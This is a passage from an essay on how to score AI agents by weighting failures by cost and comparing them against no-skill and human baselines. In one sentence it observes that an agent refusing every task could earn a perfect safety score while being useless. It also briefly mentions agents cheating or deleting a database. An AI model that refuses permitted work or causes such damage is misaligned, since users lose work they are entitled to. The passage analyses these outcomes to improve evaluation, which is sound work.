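Using a success rate still involves these judgments, because it counts every failure equally. Publishing results for several weightings of the failures lets readers apply their own. *A reproducible open-data framework for interpretable breast cancer diagnosis and cytopathology education* shows net benefit at thresholds from 5% to 95%, because a single threshold would represent only one preference. The researchers chose the range for their conclusions, 5% to 30%, in advance, which limited their freedom to pick a flattering result. Across that range, the weight of a missed cancer falls from 19 times that of a needless referral to about 2.3 times.

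Sometimes the evaluator can report the cost at which the ranking changes. The strict agent is better if an undetected fraud costs more than $45. Agent B has a lower expected cost than Agent A only if one of its rare failures costs less than 11 ordinary ones. A buyer choosing between them doesn't need to know whether a deleted database costs 200 or 2,000 times as much as a redone task, because Agent A has the lower expected cost either way.

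If even a range of costs is too speculative, evaluators can report the frequency and severity of failures separately, as Rabanser and colleagues do. Readers then have to combine the two themselves, and someone still has to decide which failures are severe.

### What replaces the market price

A market price gives forecasters a baseline that reflects the difficulty of each question. For other agents, the simplest substitute is a fixed policy that requires no skill. *Integrating Clinical Priorities into the Technical Validation of Machine Learning Classifiers* compares medical tools with treating every patient and treating none, and counts a tool as useful only if it beats both. In the refund example, when an undetected fraud costs $100, checking every request already saves $5.00 per request, so the strict agent adds only $2.78 to that saving.

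If agents are judged only by their failure rates, one that refuses every task could get a perfect safety score without being useful, because it would never cheat and would usually break no rules. Agents A and B are better than doing nothing only if their successes do more good than their failures do harm. Ignoring running costs, the value of a success must be at least 0.02 times the harm of an ordinary failure for Agent A, and 0.51 times for Agent B.

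A human baseline is more demanding. Andon Labs estimates that a person with a strong strategy could make about $63,000 in Vending-Bench 2, roughly four times GPT-6 Astra's balance. The estimate does not come from testing people. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work and found that none met the standard the organisation expects of its employees.

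People also make serious mistakes, and a fair comparison has to include them. GDPval's severity grades cover only GPT-5's work, so they don't show whether the human experts made catastrophic errors more or less often. Suppose a person fails at 3% of the tasks that Agents A and B perform, and one task in 10,000 ends in a failure with a loss of 500. The person's expected loss is about 0.08 per task, four times Agent A's but less than a sixth of Agent B's, although the person has the lowest success rate of the three.
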